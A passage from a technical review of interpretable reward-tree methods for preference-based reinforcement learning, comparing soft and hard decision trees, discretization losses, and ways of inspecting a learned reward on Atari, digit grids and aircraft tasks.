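Frosst and Hinton had run into the same problem and traced it to the sigmoid. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ in its slope is 0.25 when a node sends an input left or right with equal probability, but only 0.001 when it sends the input left with probability 0.999. A node that sends every input left with high probability therefore gets almost no gradient to correct it. The leaf on the right also hardly changes, because the gradient for its reward is proportional to the probability of reaching it.

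Their remedy, which Kalra and Brown adopted, is a penalty on unequal use of the two branches. Let $\alpha_i$ be the average probability of going left at node $i$, with each input weighted by its probability of reaching the node. The penalty added to the loss is

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big(0.5 \log \alpha_i + 0.5 \log(1-\alpha_i)\big).$$

With $\lambda$ set to 1, a node that sends half its inputs each way adds a penalty of 0.69, one that sends 90% left adds 1.20, and one that sends 99.9% left adds 3.45. The penalty depends only on the average split, so a node can still send each input firmly one way. But a node that sends every input each way with probability one half also gets the minimum penalty, even though it doesn't separate the inputs at all.

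Frosst and Hinton assumed that a tree that uses its branches fairly equally usually suits a classification task better, and the penalty did raise accuracy in their experiments. They point out that this assumption is weaker further down the tree, where a node may handle just two classes, one much more common than the other, so they halve the strength of the penalty at each level. Kalra and Brown do the same.

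Rewards often depend on rare events, which makes the assumption doubtful even at the root. If an enemy ship explodes in 2% of the frames, a node that isolates exactly those frames adds 1.97 to the penalty, almost three times the minimum. Sending ordinary frames to the same side lowers the penalty but blurs the distinction on which the reward depends. A task may also need fewer leaves than the tree has. An unreachable leaf then effectively prunes the tree by accident, and the penalty undoes that pruning.

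The penalty had mixed results on Atari. Kalra and Brown trained ten agents on the soft output of each tree and averaged the middle half of their scores. The penalty raised the average from 12.8 to 29.3 on Breakout and lowered it from 94.9 to 30.2 on Beam Rider. Scores varied a great deal between agents, and the ten runs repeated only the agent's training, not the tree's, so the difference may partly reflect how each particular tree turned out. On the digit grid, the penalty didn't fix the multi-class leaves, and it made their splits harder to interpret.

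### What each method needs in advance

| | Staged growth (Bewley and colleagues) | Soft tree (Kalra and Brown) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Growth and pruning determine it, up to 100 leaves | The user fixes the depth |
| Reward range | Follows from the trajectory scores | The user gives a list of values, or a minimum and maximum |
| Inputs | 30 features chosen with engineers | Pixels, or two measurements in the pole-balancing task |
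| Objective | A different one at each stage | The Bradley-Terry loss throughout |
| Split | One feature and a threshold | A weighted sum of all inputs, or a small convolutional network |

The main advantage of the soft tree is that it is trained on a single objective. In staged growth, each step optimises a stand-in, which can lead to a poor split, as in the earlier example where using squared error led to a split on speed instead of distance. Joint training can also find two splits that help only in combination, which a greedy search overlooks. But gradient descent can get stuck too, as the unreachable leaves show.

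Bewley and colleagues found that choosing splits by likelihood was slow and led to overfitting. Both problems seem to matter less with gradient descent. It doesn't test candidate splits one by one, and in the ten-digit task the soft tree with interpolation leaves predicted 90.8% of held-out oracle labels, compared with 92.4% for a neural network.

Staged growth adapts the size of the tree to the labels, stopping at three leaves or continuing to thirty, whereas a soft tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves whether or not the task needs them. A soft tree also has far more parameters. An axis-aligned tree with 20 leaves has 19 splits, each with one feature and one threshold. A soft tree of depth 4 for the digit images has only 15 splits, but they contain 11,775 weights and thresholds.

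### Oblique rules and hand-made features

Bewley and colleagues objected to gradient training because of its oblique splits. In their aircraft tasks, each split would combine 30 quantities, such as altitude, roll and engine thrust. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, raises the same objection to soft trees in general, citing the difficulty people have with explanations that involve more than three dimensions at once.

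Kalra and Brown reply that readable thresholds depend on hand-made features, and that this approach doesn't scale to images. Before a tree could test "distance from ball to paddle", somebody would have to write a program that finds the ball and the paddle. On their project page, they describe their own method as the first interpretable tree-based reward learning that works on images. They overstate the burden when they write that the staged method needs hand-made features for each node. The engineers drew up one list for all three aircraft tasks and the algorithm picked from it, though the list had to include everything the reward depended on. Kalra and Brown chose features in a similar way for the pole-balancing task, where it was easy to do. Their tree receives only the cart's position and the pole's angle, the two quantities the oracle used.

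Readability depends on the kind of features as well as their number. A weighted sum of 784 pixels can be shown as a picture that a person can take in at a glance, but a weighted sum of altitude, roll and thrust cannot. Frosst and Hinton concentrated on image-like data for this reason. Oblique splits are therefore a more serious drawback for the aircraft than for the digits, and the convolutional nodes for Atari can't be shown as such a picture either. Kalra and Brown compared their trees with neural networks but not with a staged tree, so there is no direct test of the two methods on the same task.

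It has also become easier to combine gradient training with readable thresholds. In May 2023, a month before Kalra and Brown first posted their paper, *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train hard, axis-aligned trees by gradient descent. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. It uses only the feature with the highest score, applies a sigmoid to the difference between that feature's value and its threshold, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass skips it, using what is called the straight-through operator. The tree stays hard throughout training and doesn't need to be converted afterwards.

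Such a tree could in principle learn a reward directly from the Bradley-Terry loss while still using one feature per split. Marton applies the method to tabular data, to images combined with tables, and to tree policies, but not to learned rewards, so it is unknown whether the method would work with labels on whole trajectories. The tree would also still need meaningful features, because choosing a single-pixel threshold by gradient descent does not make it more informative.

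## What is lost when a soft tree is made discrete

A soft tree's reward is an average over all its leaves, so nobody can trace it to a few yes-or-no tests. To read the tree as a set of rules, people have to convert it to a hard tree and then choose which version the agent trains on. If the agent trains on the soft version, the rules only approximate its reward, much as a tree fitted to a trained neural network only approximates the network. If it trains on the hard version, the rules describe its reward exactly, but gradient descent never fitted that version to the labels.

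### Two ways to harden a tree

The maximum-path output gives an input the reward of its most probable leaf instead of the average over leaves. The splits don't change, so each node still computes its weighted sum of features. Axis-aligned discretization, which Silva and colleagues proposed for tree policies, also changes the splits. Each node keeps only the feature with the largest weight, and the node's bias is divided by that weight to give a threshold.

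Suppose a node with weights of 2 and 1.5, a bias of −1 and a sharpness of 1 receives the input (0.2, 1.5). The weighted sum is 0.4 + 2.25 − 1 = 1.65, so the node sends the input left with probability 0.84. If this is the tree's only split, the maximum path also goes left. Axis-aligned discretization keeps only the first feature, because it has the larger weight, and sends an input left only if that feature exceeds 0.5. Here it is 0.2, so the input goes right.

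For this input, the conversion discarded the feature that mattered more, since the second feature added 2.25 to the sum and the first added only 0.4. Dropping a feature is the same as setting it to zero. If the second feature is typically around 1.5, a threshold of −0.625 would be fairer for the one-feature rule, and the input would go left after all. The choice of feature also depends on units, because the weight on a distance is a thousand times larger when the distance is measured in kilometres instead of metres. Rescaling all features to a mean of zero and the same spread before training would reduce both problems.

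A node that Marton and colleagues print from a soft tree policy shows how badly discretization can go. The task is CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The top node has weights of −1.14 for the cart's position, −0.30 for its velocity, 0.94 for the pole's angle and 0.11 for the pole's angular velocity, with a bias of 0.99. As written, Silva and colleagues' rule keeps the feature with the largest weight, not the largest absolute value. Here that is the pole's angle, with a threshold of −1.05, or about 60 degrees from upright in CartPole's usual units. The pole counts as fallen at 12 degrees, so practically every state would take the same branch. If the rule used absolute values, the node would test the cart's position instead.

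The maximum path is ambiguous because taking the likelier branch at each node doesn't always lead to the most probable leaf. Suppose the root sends an input left with probability 0.55, the left node divides its share 60 to 40, and the right node divides its share 90 to 10. Taking the likelier branch each time leads to a leaf with probability 0.55 × 0.6, or 0.33. The most probable leaf is on the other side, with probability 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41. Kalra and Brown use the most probable leaf. The two methods must agree if the leaf reached branch by branch has a probability above one half. In a tree of depth 4, that is certain when every branch on the way has a probability of at least 0.85.

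### How a preference can reverse

In a tree with one split and two leaves, with rewards of 1 and 0, rounding a leaf's probability from 0.55 up to 1 changes the reward of a single step by 0.45. But a return is the sum of the rewards at each step, and the steps of a trajectory are often similar, so the errors can all have the same sign and add up.

| Trajectory | Probability of reaching the leaf worth 1 | Soft return | Maximum-path return |
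|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55 on all ten steps | 5.5 | 10 |
| Q | 0.99 on six steps, 0.4 on four | 7.54 | 6 |

With the soft returns, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers Q, but with the maximum-path returns it gives 0.02. If the labeller did prefer Q, training had fitted the label well, but the conversion reversed the prediction. P's return increases the most because the node's routing was uncertain for every step in P.

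### Soft and maximum-path rewards compared

Kalra and Brown trained agents on both outputs of the same trees. In CartPole, an oracle labelled 2,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories, and the researchers trained ten agents on each output. All ten agents with the maximum-path reward reached the highest possible score of 200. Those with the soft reward averaged 190.9, and those with a neural-network reward averaged 156.3, partly because three of them seem to have forgotten what they had learned. The conversion cost nothing here. (When the cart started at the edge of its track, agents failed with either output, because the tree had learned the wrong rule in the first place.)

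The loss from making the tree discrete grew with the size of the task on the grids of handwritten digits, which also used oracle labels. For trees with interpolation leaves, the table gives the agent's return as a percentage of the best possible and the share of held-out comparisons that the reward predicted correctly.

| Digits | Leaves | Return, soft | Return, maximum path | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, maximum path |
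|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 99.98% | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| 0 to 9 | 16 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 81.8% |

A larger tree has more nodes on each path, so there are more places where the conversion rounds a probability near one half. The soft tree can also output a value that no leaf holds, because it averages its leaves. If a badly written 4 goes half to a leaf with value 3 and half to a leaf with value 5, the average is still 4, but the maximum path gives 3 or 5. That probably explains part of the loss with ten digits.

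With ten digits, accuracy fell by nine points, twice as much as the return did. Two routes through a grid often have similar totals, so small errors can reverse a comparison, whereas an agent can do well as long as its reward separates the good squares from the bad ones. A tree can also lose little in the conversion and still give a poor reward. With multi-class leaves on the digits 0 to 3, the return was 71.7% for both the soft and discrete outputs, because the soft tree already sent nearly every input firmly down one path and the conversion changed almost nothing.

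Kalra and Brown report evidence that the soft output leads to the best performance on the Atari games. They tested each game with and without the penalty that encourages a node to use both branches equally. The table gives the mean score of ten agents, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores.

| Game and training | Soft, mean | Maximum path, mean | Soft, middle half | Maximum path, middle half |
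|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, no penalty | 20.2 (34.4) | 50.0 (105.3) | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Breakout, penalty | 83.5 (130.9) | 51.5 (100.6) | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| Beam Rider, no penalty | 237.2 (322.2) | 189.4 (284.6) | 94.9 | 64.1 |
| Beam Rider, penalty | 39.9 (40.7) | 107.6 (288.2) | 30.2 | 7.6 |

The best result for each game comes from a soft output. Within the same tree, however, the maximum path has a higher mean than the soft output in two of the four cases, Breakout without the penalty and Beam Rider with it. The soft output has the higher interquartile mean in three of the four. The two measures rank the outputs differently in the last row because a few agents scored very well with the maximum-path reward while most scored close to nothing.

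If the spreads in the table are the variation between ten agents, each of the four differences in means is smaller than its standard error. Each setting also had only one tree. The table is compatible with a real advantage for the soft output on Atari, but also with no difference. Neither output matched the neural-network reward's interquartile means of 48.9 on Breakout and 254.9 on Beam Rider.

### Shaped rewards and readable ones

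Kalra and Brown suspect that the maximum-path reward is too sparse for complex tasks, giving the agent too little guidance on the way to a good state. They describe a tension between a highly shaped reward, which helps the agent learn, and a simple one that people can read.

Suppose the near leaf in the earlier near-far split has a reward of 1 and the far leaf 0, with the boundary at a distance of 1 and a sharpness of 1. At distances of 4, 3 and 2, the soft output is 0.05, 0.12 and 0.27, so an agent earns more as it comes closer. The maximum-path output lacks this shaping and is 0 at all three distances, so the agent has to find the boundary by chance. Inside the boundary, the soft output still rises, from 0.52 at a distance of 0.9 to 0.71 at 0.1, while the maximum-path output is 1 at both. The soft reward is therefore easier to learn from, but it defines a somewhat different task, in which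 the agent earns more by moving closer even after it has crossed the boundary.

The experiments only weakly support the idea that sparsity caused the losses. Every square of the digit grids carries a reward, so the loss there more likely comes from wrong values. In the Breakout tree without the penalty, only two of the four leaves were reachable, so the maximum-path reward had just two values. Yet this is the only case where the maximum path did better on both measures. Bewley and colleagues used hard trees throughout their aircraft experiments, and their agents flew well with about 20 leaves. The trouble on Atari may come more from having only four leaves than from making them hard.

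A coarse reward can even be an advantage. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that many neural networks that score language models' answers give different scores to equally good answers. When asked to score answers to a prompt requesting a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a popular reward model gave one correct answer, Novak Djokovic, −1.3 and another, the men's doubles winner Robert Farah, −19.3, slightly below a wrong answer. A model trained on such scores can learn to pursue meaningless differences. The researchers estimated the uncertainty of each score by switching off random parts of the network, used these estimates to group the answers into a few levels, and trained on the levels instead of the raw scores. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, this was never significantly worse and often much better.

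They also prove that if a score equals the true level of quality plus an error of less than half the gap between levels, cutting halfway between the levels removes all the error and keeps every real distinction. Some of the slope in a soft tree may be such error. But the maximum path switches leaves wherever another leaf becomes more probable, which need not be halfway between two real levels. Viswanathan and colleagues also score complete answers, so their models don't need guidance along a route of several hundred steps.

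### Reducing each split to one feature

No published study appears to have measured how axis-aligned discretization affects a reward tree. Kalra and Brown tested only the maximum path, so the evidence comes from tree policies.

Marton and colleagues trained soft tree policies on five control tasks, discretized them, and compared them with SYMPOL, their method for learning hard, axis-aligned policies directly. Each figure is an average over five training runs with five test episodes each, and higher is better.

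| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after discretization | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| Mountain Car | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |

Discretization did serious damage everywhere except on Mountain Car, where the soft tree had learned almost nothing. The sizes of the trees may help explain this. After discretizing, the researchers removed splits that could never affect the output, for instance because the threshold lay outside the feature's range. This left an average of 14 nodes for CartPole and 3 for Mountain Car, compared with 255 in a full tree of the depth they used.

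Silva and colleagues got much better results with their own method. Discretization lowered the score of their best CartPole tree from 500 to 499.5, and that of a tree for tracking wildfires with drones from −32.0 to −36.4. On Lunar Lander, however, the score dropped from 97.9 to −88. They discretized only the best agent from a search over many tree sizes, which may explain some of the difference on CartPole.

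*CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) trained soft trees to imitate a hand-written controller. The soft trees scored 500 on CartPole at every depth, but the discretized ones scored about 40, the lowest of the three studies. Agreement with the controller fell from 94% to 50%, which is no better than choosing between the two actions at random. All three studies had perfect soft scores, but their scores after discretization were 499.5, 128 and 40, so the soft score does not predict how well the discrete tree will perform.

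CartPole shows why one feature may not be enough. Ding and colleagues quote a simple solution, which is to push the cart right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive. If the pole leans slightly left, at −0.05, but swings right at 0.5, the sum is 0.35 and the cart should go right. Axis-aligned discretization keeps only the angle, because it has the larger weight, so the discrete tree pushes the cart left. A deeper axis-aligned tree could approximate the slanted boundary with more splits, but the conversion can't add any.

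To remedy this, they put two trees in a row. The first computes a few weighted sums of the features, and the second splits on those sums, so even a split on one sum can use several of the original features. On CartPole, the cascaded trees still scored between 489 and 500 after both parts were discretized, but on Lunar Lander, discretizing lowered the best one's score from 199.5 to 7.1. Readers also have to understand the weighted sums, though all the splits in the second tree use the same few.

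These figures don't carry over directly to rewards. A converted policy has to act at once, and one wrong push can tip the pole. A converted reward tree would normally be used to train a new agent. Many errors in a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged, and in those cases the conversion does no harm. But an agent searches for high rewards, so if the conversion gives the wrong states a high reward, training will tend to lead the agent to them. A first test would be easy to run, since Kalra and Brown's CartPole tree has only two inputs and three splits.

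### Hardening the tree gradually

The gap between the soft and hard versions shrinks if the splits are already sharp when training ends. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, tested this on an artificial classification task with two features and four classes. They controlled the sharpness with a temperature, the inverse of the parameter $\beta$. After training, they "froze" the tree, so that each node kept its full weighted sum but sent an input entirely down the likelier branch.

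| Temperature during training | Accuracy of the soft tree | Accuracy of the frozen tree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 throughout | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 throughout | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Falling from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Falling from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

Training with sharp splits from the start leaves only a small gap between the soft tree and its discrete version, but the tree is poor because the gradient vanishes for most inputs. Starting with soft splits and sharpening them gradually avoids this, and cuts the loss from making the tree discrete from more than seven points to 0.05. In a reward tree, sharpening would bring the reward that people read close to the reward that the agent gets. It would also flatten the slopes that help the agent learn, so the tradeoff between shaping and readability would remain.

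Frozen trees still have multi-feature splits. To simplify them, Moayyedi and Yang add a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and then prune. In their main application, a policy for maintaining steel bridges, a tree with over 9,000 parameters shrank to a single split. The average lifetime cost rose from 1,577 to 1,594, which is within the noise. The remaining rule chooses repair over routine maintenance if

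$$5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of the girders in the best and second-best condition. Axis-aligned discretization would do little harm to this rule. Without $s_2$, the threshold for $s_1$ is 0.68, and since the shares can't add up to more than 1, including $s_2$ never raises it above 0.71. One-feature splits are safe when a single weight dominates and the features have the same scale, as they do here and don't in CartPole.

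Discretizing abruptly and then training further seems to work less well. *DiPRL* (2026), which studies policies written as short programs, gives an example in which an earlier method selects its most probable program halfway through training. The score drops immediately and does not recover during the rest of training, because the selected program has too few branches left to express a good policy.

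Trying to repair a hardened reward tree by refitting only its leaf rewards to the labels can make it worse, because the refit can't correct a boundary that is in the wrong place. In the example with P and Q, the hardened tree puts all ten steps of P in the leaf worth 1, but only six steps of Q. If the only label is that Q is better, refitting gives the other leaf the higher reward, which reverses the original order of the two leaves.

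Another approach is to build the soft tree one node at a time. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) fits the top node first, divides the data between its branches, and then repeatedly extends the leaf whose output differs most from that of the neural network the tree is imitating. The resulting tree is lopsided, with long branches only where the network's policy is complicated. With enough nodes, these trees earned rewards closer to the network's than full trees of the same size did.

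The researchers reduce each split to its largest-weighted feature only after training, and they don't report scores from before and after the conversion, so it's unclear whether lopsided trees lose less in the conversion. Converting each node before fitting the ones below it might help, because the lower nodes could then make up for some of the errors above them. The method needs a target output for every state, which comparisons of trajectories don't supply. A neural-network reward could supply one, and Kalra and Brown suggest distilling such networks into trees as future work.

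### Training a hard tree from the start

A tree that is hard throughout training loses nothing in conversion, because it is never converted. For imitation, ordinary tree-growing algorithms can be enough. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) fitted hard and soft trees to about 167,000 decisions by a neural network on Mountain Car. Hard trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the network, and the soft trees scored lower on average. However, Mountain Car has only two features, which makes axis-aligned splits easy. On Pendulum, Marton and colleagues found that hard trees fitted to a network's decisions scored −854 at best, far below the network.

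SYMPOL trains the hard tree directly by trial and error, so the tree people read is the same one that was scored. Moving a split near the top changes which inputs reach the nodes below it, so Marton and colleagues let the agent gather more and more experience between updates as training goes on. After pruning, the finished trees had about 50 nodes on average. A small hard tree is still limited, even when no conversion is needed. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL beat both versions of the soft tree but scored −57, while the neural network scored 241.

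Like GradTree, SYMPOL relies on the straight-through operator, which ignores rounding when it computes the gradient. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, object that training then follows the gradient of a different function from the one in use. They describe two consequences for trees that predict numbers, as reward trees do. First, all the leaves influence how the splits change, although only one leaf produced the prediction. Second, only that leaf learns from the input. If a split later sends the input to a neighbouring leaf, that leaf has not been trained on it and makes a large error, so the gradient tends to push the input back. Many leaves end up hardly used. Kalra and Brown's soft trees had the same problem for a different reason.

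As an alternative to straight-through training, Panda and colleagues start with several leaves per input, combine the outputs of the most suitable ones, and gradually reduce the number to one. At every stage, the same function makes the prediction and supplies the gradient, and neighbouring leaves get some training before any of them is used alone. They compared both versions with a strong method that doesn't train the whole tree by gradient descent. The straight-through version was less accurate than that method on 60% of the benchmarks, and the new version was more accurate on 80%. However, the splits are still oblique.

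## Reading a reward tree

With a fitted reward tree, a person can work out why a single step earned its reward, how a whole episode earned its return, and which comparisons lie behind both. The fullest example comes from the aircraft experiments. Bewley and colleagues took the best of their trees for Chase, the task in which the agent pursues an erratically turning jet, and examined it leaf by leaf. The tree has 17 leaves and therefore 16 splits. An oracle supplied all the labels, using the reward

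$$-\big(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\big).$$

The sight error is the angle between the direction the agent's jet points and the direction to the other jet. The bracket again equals 1 when its condition holds. Since the right answer is known, anyone can check the tree against it, which wouldn't be possible if pilots had given the labels.

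### One path and the whole tree

To explain a single reward, a reader starts at the top of the tree and notes the result of each test on the way to a leaf. In the Chase tree, a step might pass the tests "distance above 43.3", "distance below 73" and "altitude below 50", and end in a leaf with a low reward. Repeated tests of the same feature merge into a range, so even a long path usually gives a short list of conditions. The list is exact, because the agent receives exactly the reward in that leaf. But it doesn't show how close the step was to a threshold. Altitudes of 51 and 500 can fall in the same leaf, though a jet at 51 could drop below 50 a moment later and incur a heavy loss.

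Reading all the paths gives the rules of the whole model. The Chase tree uses all four features in the oracle's formula, broadly in the right way. For example, smaller sight errors lead to leaves with higher rewards. It has the altitude threshold of 50, but its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, far above the ideal distance of 20. The tree therefore gives the same reward at distances of 40, 20 and 5 if nothing else changes, whereas the oracle would subtract 20, 0 and 15 respectively.

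The tree also splits on features that the oracle does not use. One is closing speed, and the tree gives a lower reward when the jets are moving apart. Bewley and colleagues take such splits as a sign of some causal confusion, but point out that this one may help the agent by rewarding progress towards the other jet.

A diagram of the tree doesn't show how much evidence each leaf has unless it includes step counts next to the rewards. Without them, a leaf based on a thousand steps looks the same as a leaf based on one.

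### Checking the leaves against the oracle

Bewley and colleagues plotted the tree's reward against the oracle's for all 4,000 steps in the 200 training trajectories. The points in each leaf lie on one horizontal line because the tree gives them the same reward. The correlation is 0.903, so a straight line would account for about 82% of the variation in the oracle's reward.

The lines show more than the correlation does. Most are short, which means that the oracle also gives similar rewards to the steps within each of those leaves. Leaf 16 has a longer line because the oracle scores several of its steps very badly and others well. Bewley and colleagues suggest splitting this leaf again, perhaps at an altitude of 50.

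Leaf 13 contains a single step, from trajectory 77, so its reward is that trajectory's score divided by 20. The leaf's reward is high because the trajectory was the eighth best of the 200, but at that step the jets were more than 73 apart and the oracle gave a low reward. This could happen because the published procedure sets no minimum number of steps for a leaf. The correlation of 0.903 doesn't reveal the error, since one point in 4,000 barely affects it.

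The plot covers only states that the agent visited during training, and it needs the true reward. With human labels, a reader could still list the number of steps in each leaf and the spread of the scores behind it. This would have shown that leaf 13 was poorly supported, but not that it was wrong.

### Drawing leaves as boxes

If a tree tests only two features, one drawing can show the whole tree. In FoodLava, the maze task, Bewley and Lecue drew each leaf as a rectangle on the floor plan, coloured by its reward, and drew the agent's routes on top. The drawing shows whether the rectangle with the highest reward covers the food and whether the routes end there.

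With more than two features, boxes that are separate in the full space can overlap in the drawing. Where they overlap, Bewley and Lecue average the boxes' colours, weighted by the number of recorded steps in each box. Suppose two leaves cover the same patch of floor, one for slow movement with a reward of 1 and one for fast movement with a reward of −1. If 80 of the recorded steps there were slow and 20 were fast, the patch gets the colour for 0.6, though neither leaf has that reward. The drawing also doesn't show that the reward depends on speed.

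The Chase tree can use 30 features. Bewley and colleagues drew only its top part, where every split tests distance or altitude. The rectangles in this drawing don't overlap, but the full tree divides some of them further by other features, so one rectangle can represent several leaves with different rewards.

### Time in each leaf and written accounts

A diagram of the tree shows what would earn a reward, but not what the agent does. To show the agent's behaviour, Bewley and Lecue counted the steps it spent in each leaf in every episode and displayed the counts as a heatmap, with one row per leaf and one column per episode. Multiplying each row by its leaf's reward gives that leaf's contribution to the return in each episode. Each column then sums to the episode's total return, which is the only quantity an ordinary learning curve shows.

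In one FoodLava run with oracle labels, the agent trained for 300 more episodes after the tree was final. At first it spent about as much time in leaf 2 as in leaf 9, which covered the food. By about episode 250, it spent most of its time in leaf 9. It still failed occasionally, and a chart of the number of steps in each leaf shows that it got stuck in leaf 1 in those episodes. The chart doesn't show the order of the steps or the agent's position within a leaf.

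A written account of an episode restores the order of the steps. Bewley and colleagues wrote one for trajectory 191 in Chase, a rare case where the agent went below the safe altitude. Its 20 steps fall in only four leaves. The text is laid out like a small program, with each rule next to the steps at which it applied and its effect on the reward. The reward starts fairly high, rises gradually over the first 16 steps as the distance falls to between 43.3 and 73, and drops sharply when the altitude falls below 50. The oracle's rewards, rescaled and plotted over the tree's, follow the same course.

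In their 2023 aircraft paper, Bewley and colleagues imagine using such accounts to score trajectories flown by human pilots and explain the scores. A pilot could see from the account which steps reduced the score, but not why the agent flew so low, because that depends on the agent's planning and its model of the aircraft, which aren't part of the tree.

Accounts also help when two episodes have similar returns. In RoboCar, where a car has to reach a goal, Bewley and Lecue wrote report cards listing the leaves visited in two late episodes. Both episodes ranked in the top tenth by the learned reward, but only one car had reached the goal.

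### From a leaf's reward to the comparisons behind it

Bewley and colleagues traced the evidence for leaf 1 in their diagram of distance and altitude. This leaf covers steps below an altitude of 50 and has a very low reward. It contains 30 steps from four trajectories (18, 21, 47 and 48). To find out why its reward is so much lower than neighbouring leaf 2's, they looked for comparisons between a trajectory that visits leaf 1 and one that visits leaf 2. The oracle preferred the trajectory that stays out of leaf 1 in all 49 of these comparisons.

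The comparisons affect the leaf through the trajectory scores. Four trajectories that lose repeatedly rank near the bottom, so all 30 steps in the leaf have low scores.

Suppose the four trajectories score 0, 10, 10 and 20 and have 12, 9, 6 and 3 steps in the leaf. Each episode has 20 steps, so their scores per step are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The leaf's reward is the average over its 30 steps, (0 + 4.5 + 3 + 3)/30, or 0.35. If the trajectories in the neighbouring leaf typically score 50, that leaf's reward is about 2.5.

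The four trajectories have 80 steps in total. The 50 steps outside leaf 1 receive the same low per-step scores as those inside it, but in other leaves they are averaged with steps from better trajectories. Leaf 1 has a very low reward because only poor trajectories entered it. The algorithm assigns this reward without testing whether altitude caused the losses, and the 49 comparisons don't prove that it did. All four trajectories come from the first quarter of the run, when the agent was probably still flying badly in other ways.

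Comparisons between two poor trajectories are more informative, because general clumsiness is a weaker explanation for why one of them lost. Trajectories 43 and 56 have low scores, yet the oracle preferred them to 21 and 47. Here the oracle's formula shows why 21 and 47 lost, because it penalises a step below 50 as much as a step spent 100 units too far from the other jet. With human labels, a reader would have to watch the trajectories or ask the labellers to find the reason.

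Leaf 1 also covers only part of the altitude rule. Trajectory 191 went below an altitude of 50 too, but it isn't one of the four trajectories that reached leaf 1, so another leaf must have scored its low steps, presumably at a different range of distances. To learn how the tree treats low flying, a reader has to find every leaf that covers it.

Bewley and Lecue devised a chart that shows the evidence for one leaf's reward. Each labelled trajectory is a horizontal line. The line's height is the trajectory's score per step, and its length is the time the trajectory spent in the leaf. The leaf's reward is the average height of the lines, weighted by length, so a reader can see whether it is based on many trajectories with similar scores or a few with different scores. The chart doesn't show individual comparisons.

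### Following a tree through its revisions

Bewley and Lecue use the same FoodLava run, which they picked at random from five, to show how to follow a tree's edits from batch to batch. They drew the rectangles after each of the ten batches of labels and linked them with a graph that shows which leaves had split or merged.

The graph shows four leaves merging into one at the fourth batch. Between the eighth and tenth batches, the algorithm split a leaf, merged the parts again, and then split it at a different threshold. This produced leaf 9, which has the highest reward and covers horizontal positions of at least 7.95 and vertical positions of at least 8.06. The food area runs from 8 to the walls at 10 in both directions, so leaf 9 covers 97% of it, and only about 2% of the leaf lies outside it. The boundary became this accurate only in the last three batches, which contain about half of the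 labels.

The finished tree has nine leaves, although four would be enough to represent the true reward, which is 1 in the food, −1 in the lava and 0 elsewhere. A history of the tree helps a reader find out when the extra leaves appeared and which labels arrived just before. However, it records only the net change after each batch, so it omits any split that the algorithm made and pruned within the same update.

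The Chase tree has no such history, because the algorithm regrew it after every episode. Bewley and colleagues also compared reward models without using their rules. They measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the same 200 trajectories, then placed all 30 models for a task, together with the oracle, on a map where similar models are close together. For Follow, the neural networks formed a tight cluster near the oracle. For Land, the areas covered by the three types of model overlapped, so their rankings were broadly alike. The map works for any reward model, but it can't show which rule makes two models rank trajectories differently.

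### Heatmaps and sorted images for soft trees

Kalra and Brown show what each node in their soft trees on images responds to. Their clearest example is the four-leaf tree for grids of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, which they trained on an oracle's comparisons.

A node's heatmap shows how much the probability of going left changes when each pixel of a blank image is switched on and off in turn. The top node, which sends 1s and 2s left and 0s and 3s right, responds most strongly to pixels in the lower middle of the image. 1s and 2s have ink there, but that area is empty inside a 0 and between two of the points of a 3. The left node below it separates 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1 and the curves of the 2. The right node separates 0s from 3s by the left-hand curve of the 0 and the middle point of the 3.

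For a node that computes a weighted sum, switching on pixel $j$ changes the probability by

$$\sigma(\beta(w_j + b)) - \sigma(\beta b).$$

A larger weight always gives a larger change, so the heatmap ranks the pixels by weight. The change also depends on the bias $b$. With $\beta = 1$, a pixel of weight 0.5 changes the probability by 0.12 if the bias is 0, but by only 0.007 if the bias is 4. A faint pixel in one node's heatmap may therefore have the same weight as a bright pixel in another's. The method is less informative for a convolutional node, because the node's response to an isolated dot may not resemble its response to a whole stroke.

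As a check, Kalra and Brown trained the same kind of tree on the digits' actual labels. Its heatmaps looked about as readable as those of the tree trained on comparisons. This suggests that comparisons were enough to learn clear splits, though the researchers judged the readability themselves.

Their other display, which they call a synthetic trace, sorts images by the probability that a node sends them left. In the digit tree, the top node's trace has images with a vertical stroke at one end and rounder images at the other. Traces also work with convolutional nodes, so Kalra and Brown used them for Atari, showing only the first and last frame of each trace. In Breakout, the two frames for the top node differ in how many bricks are missing.

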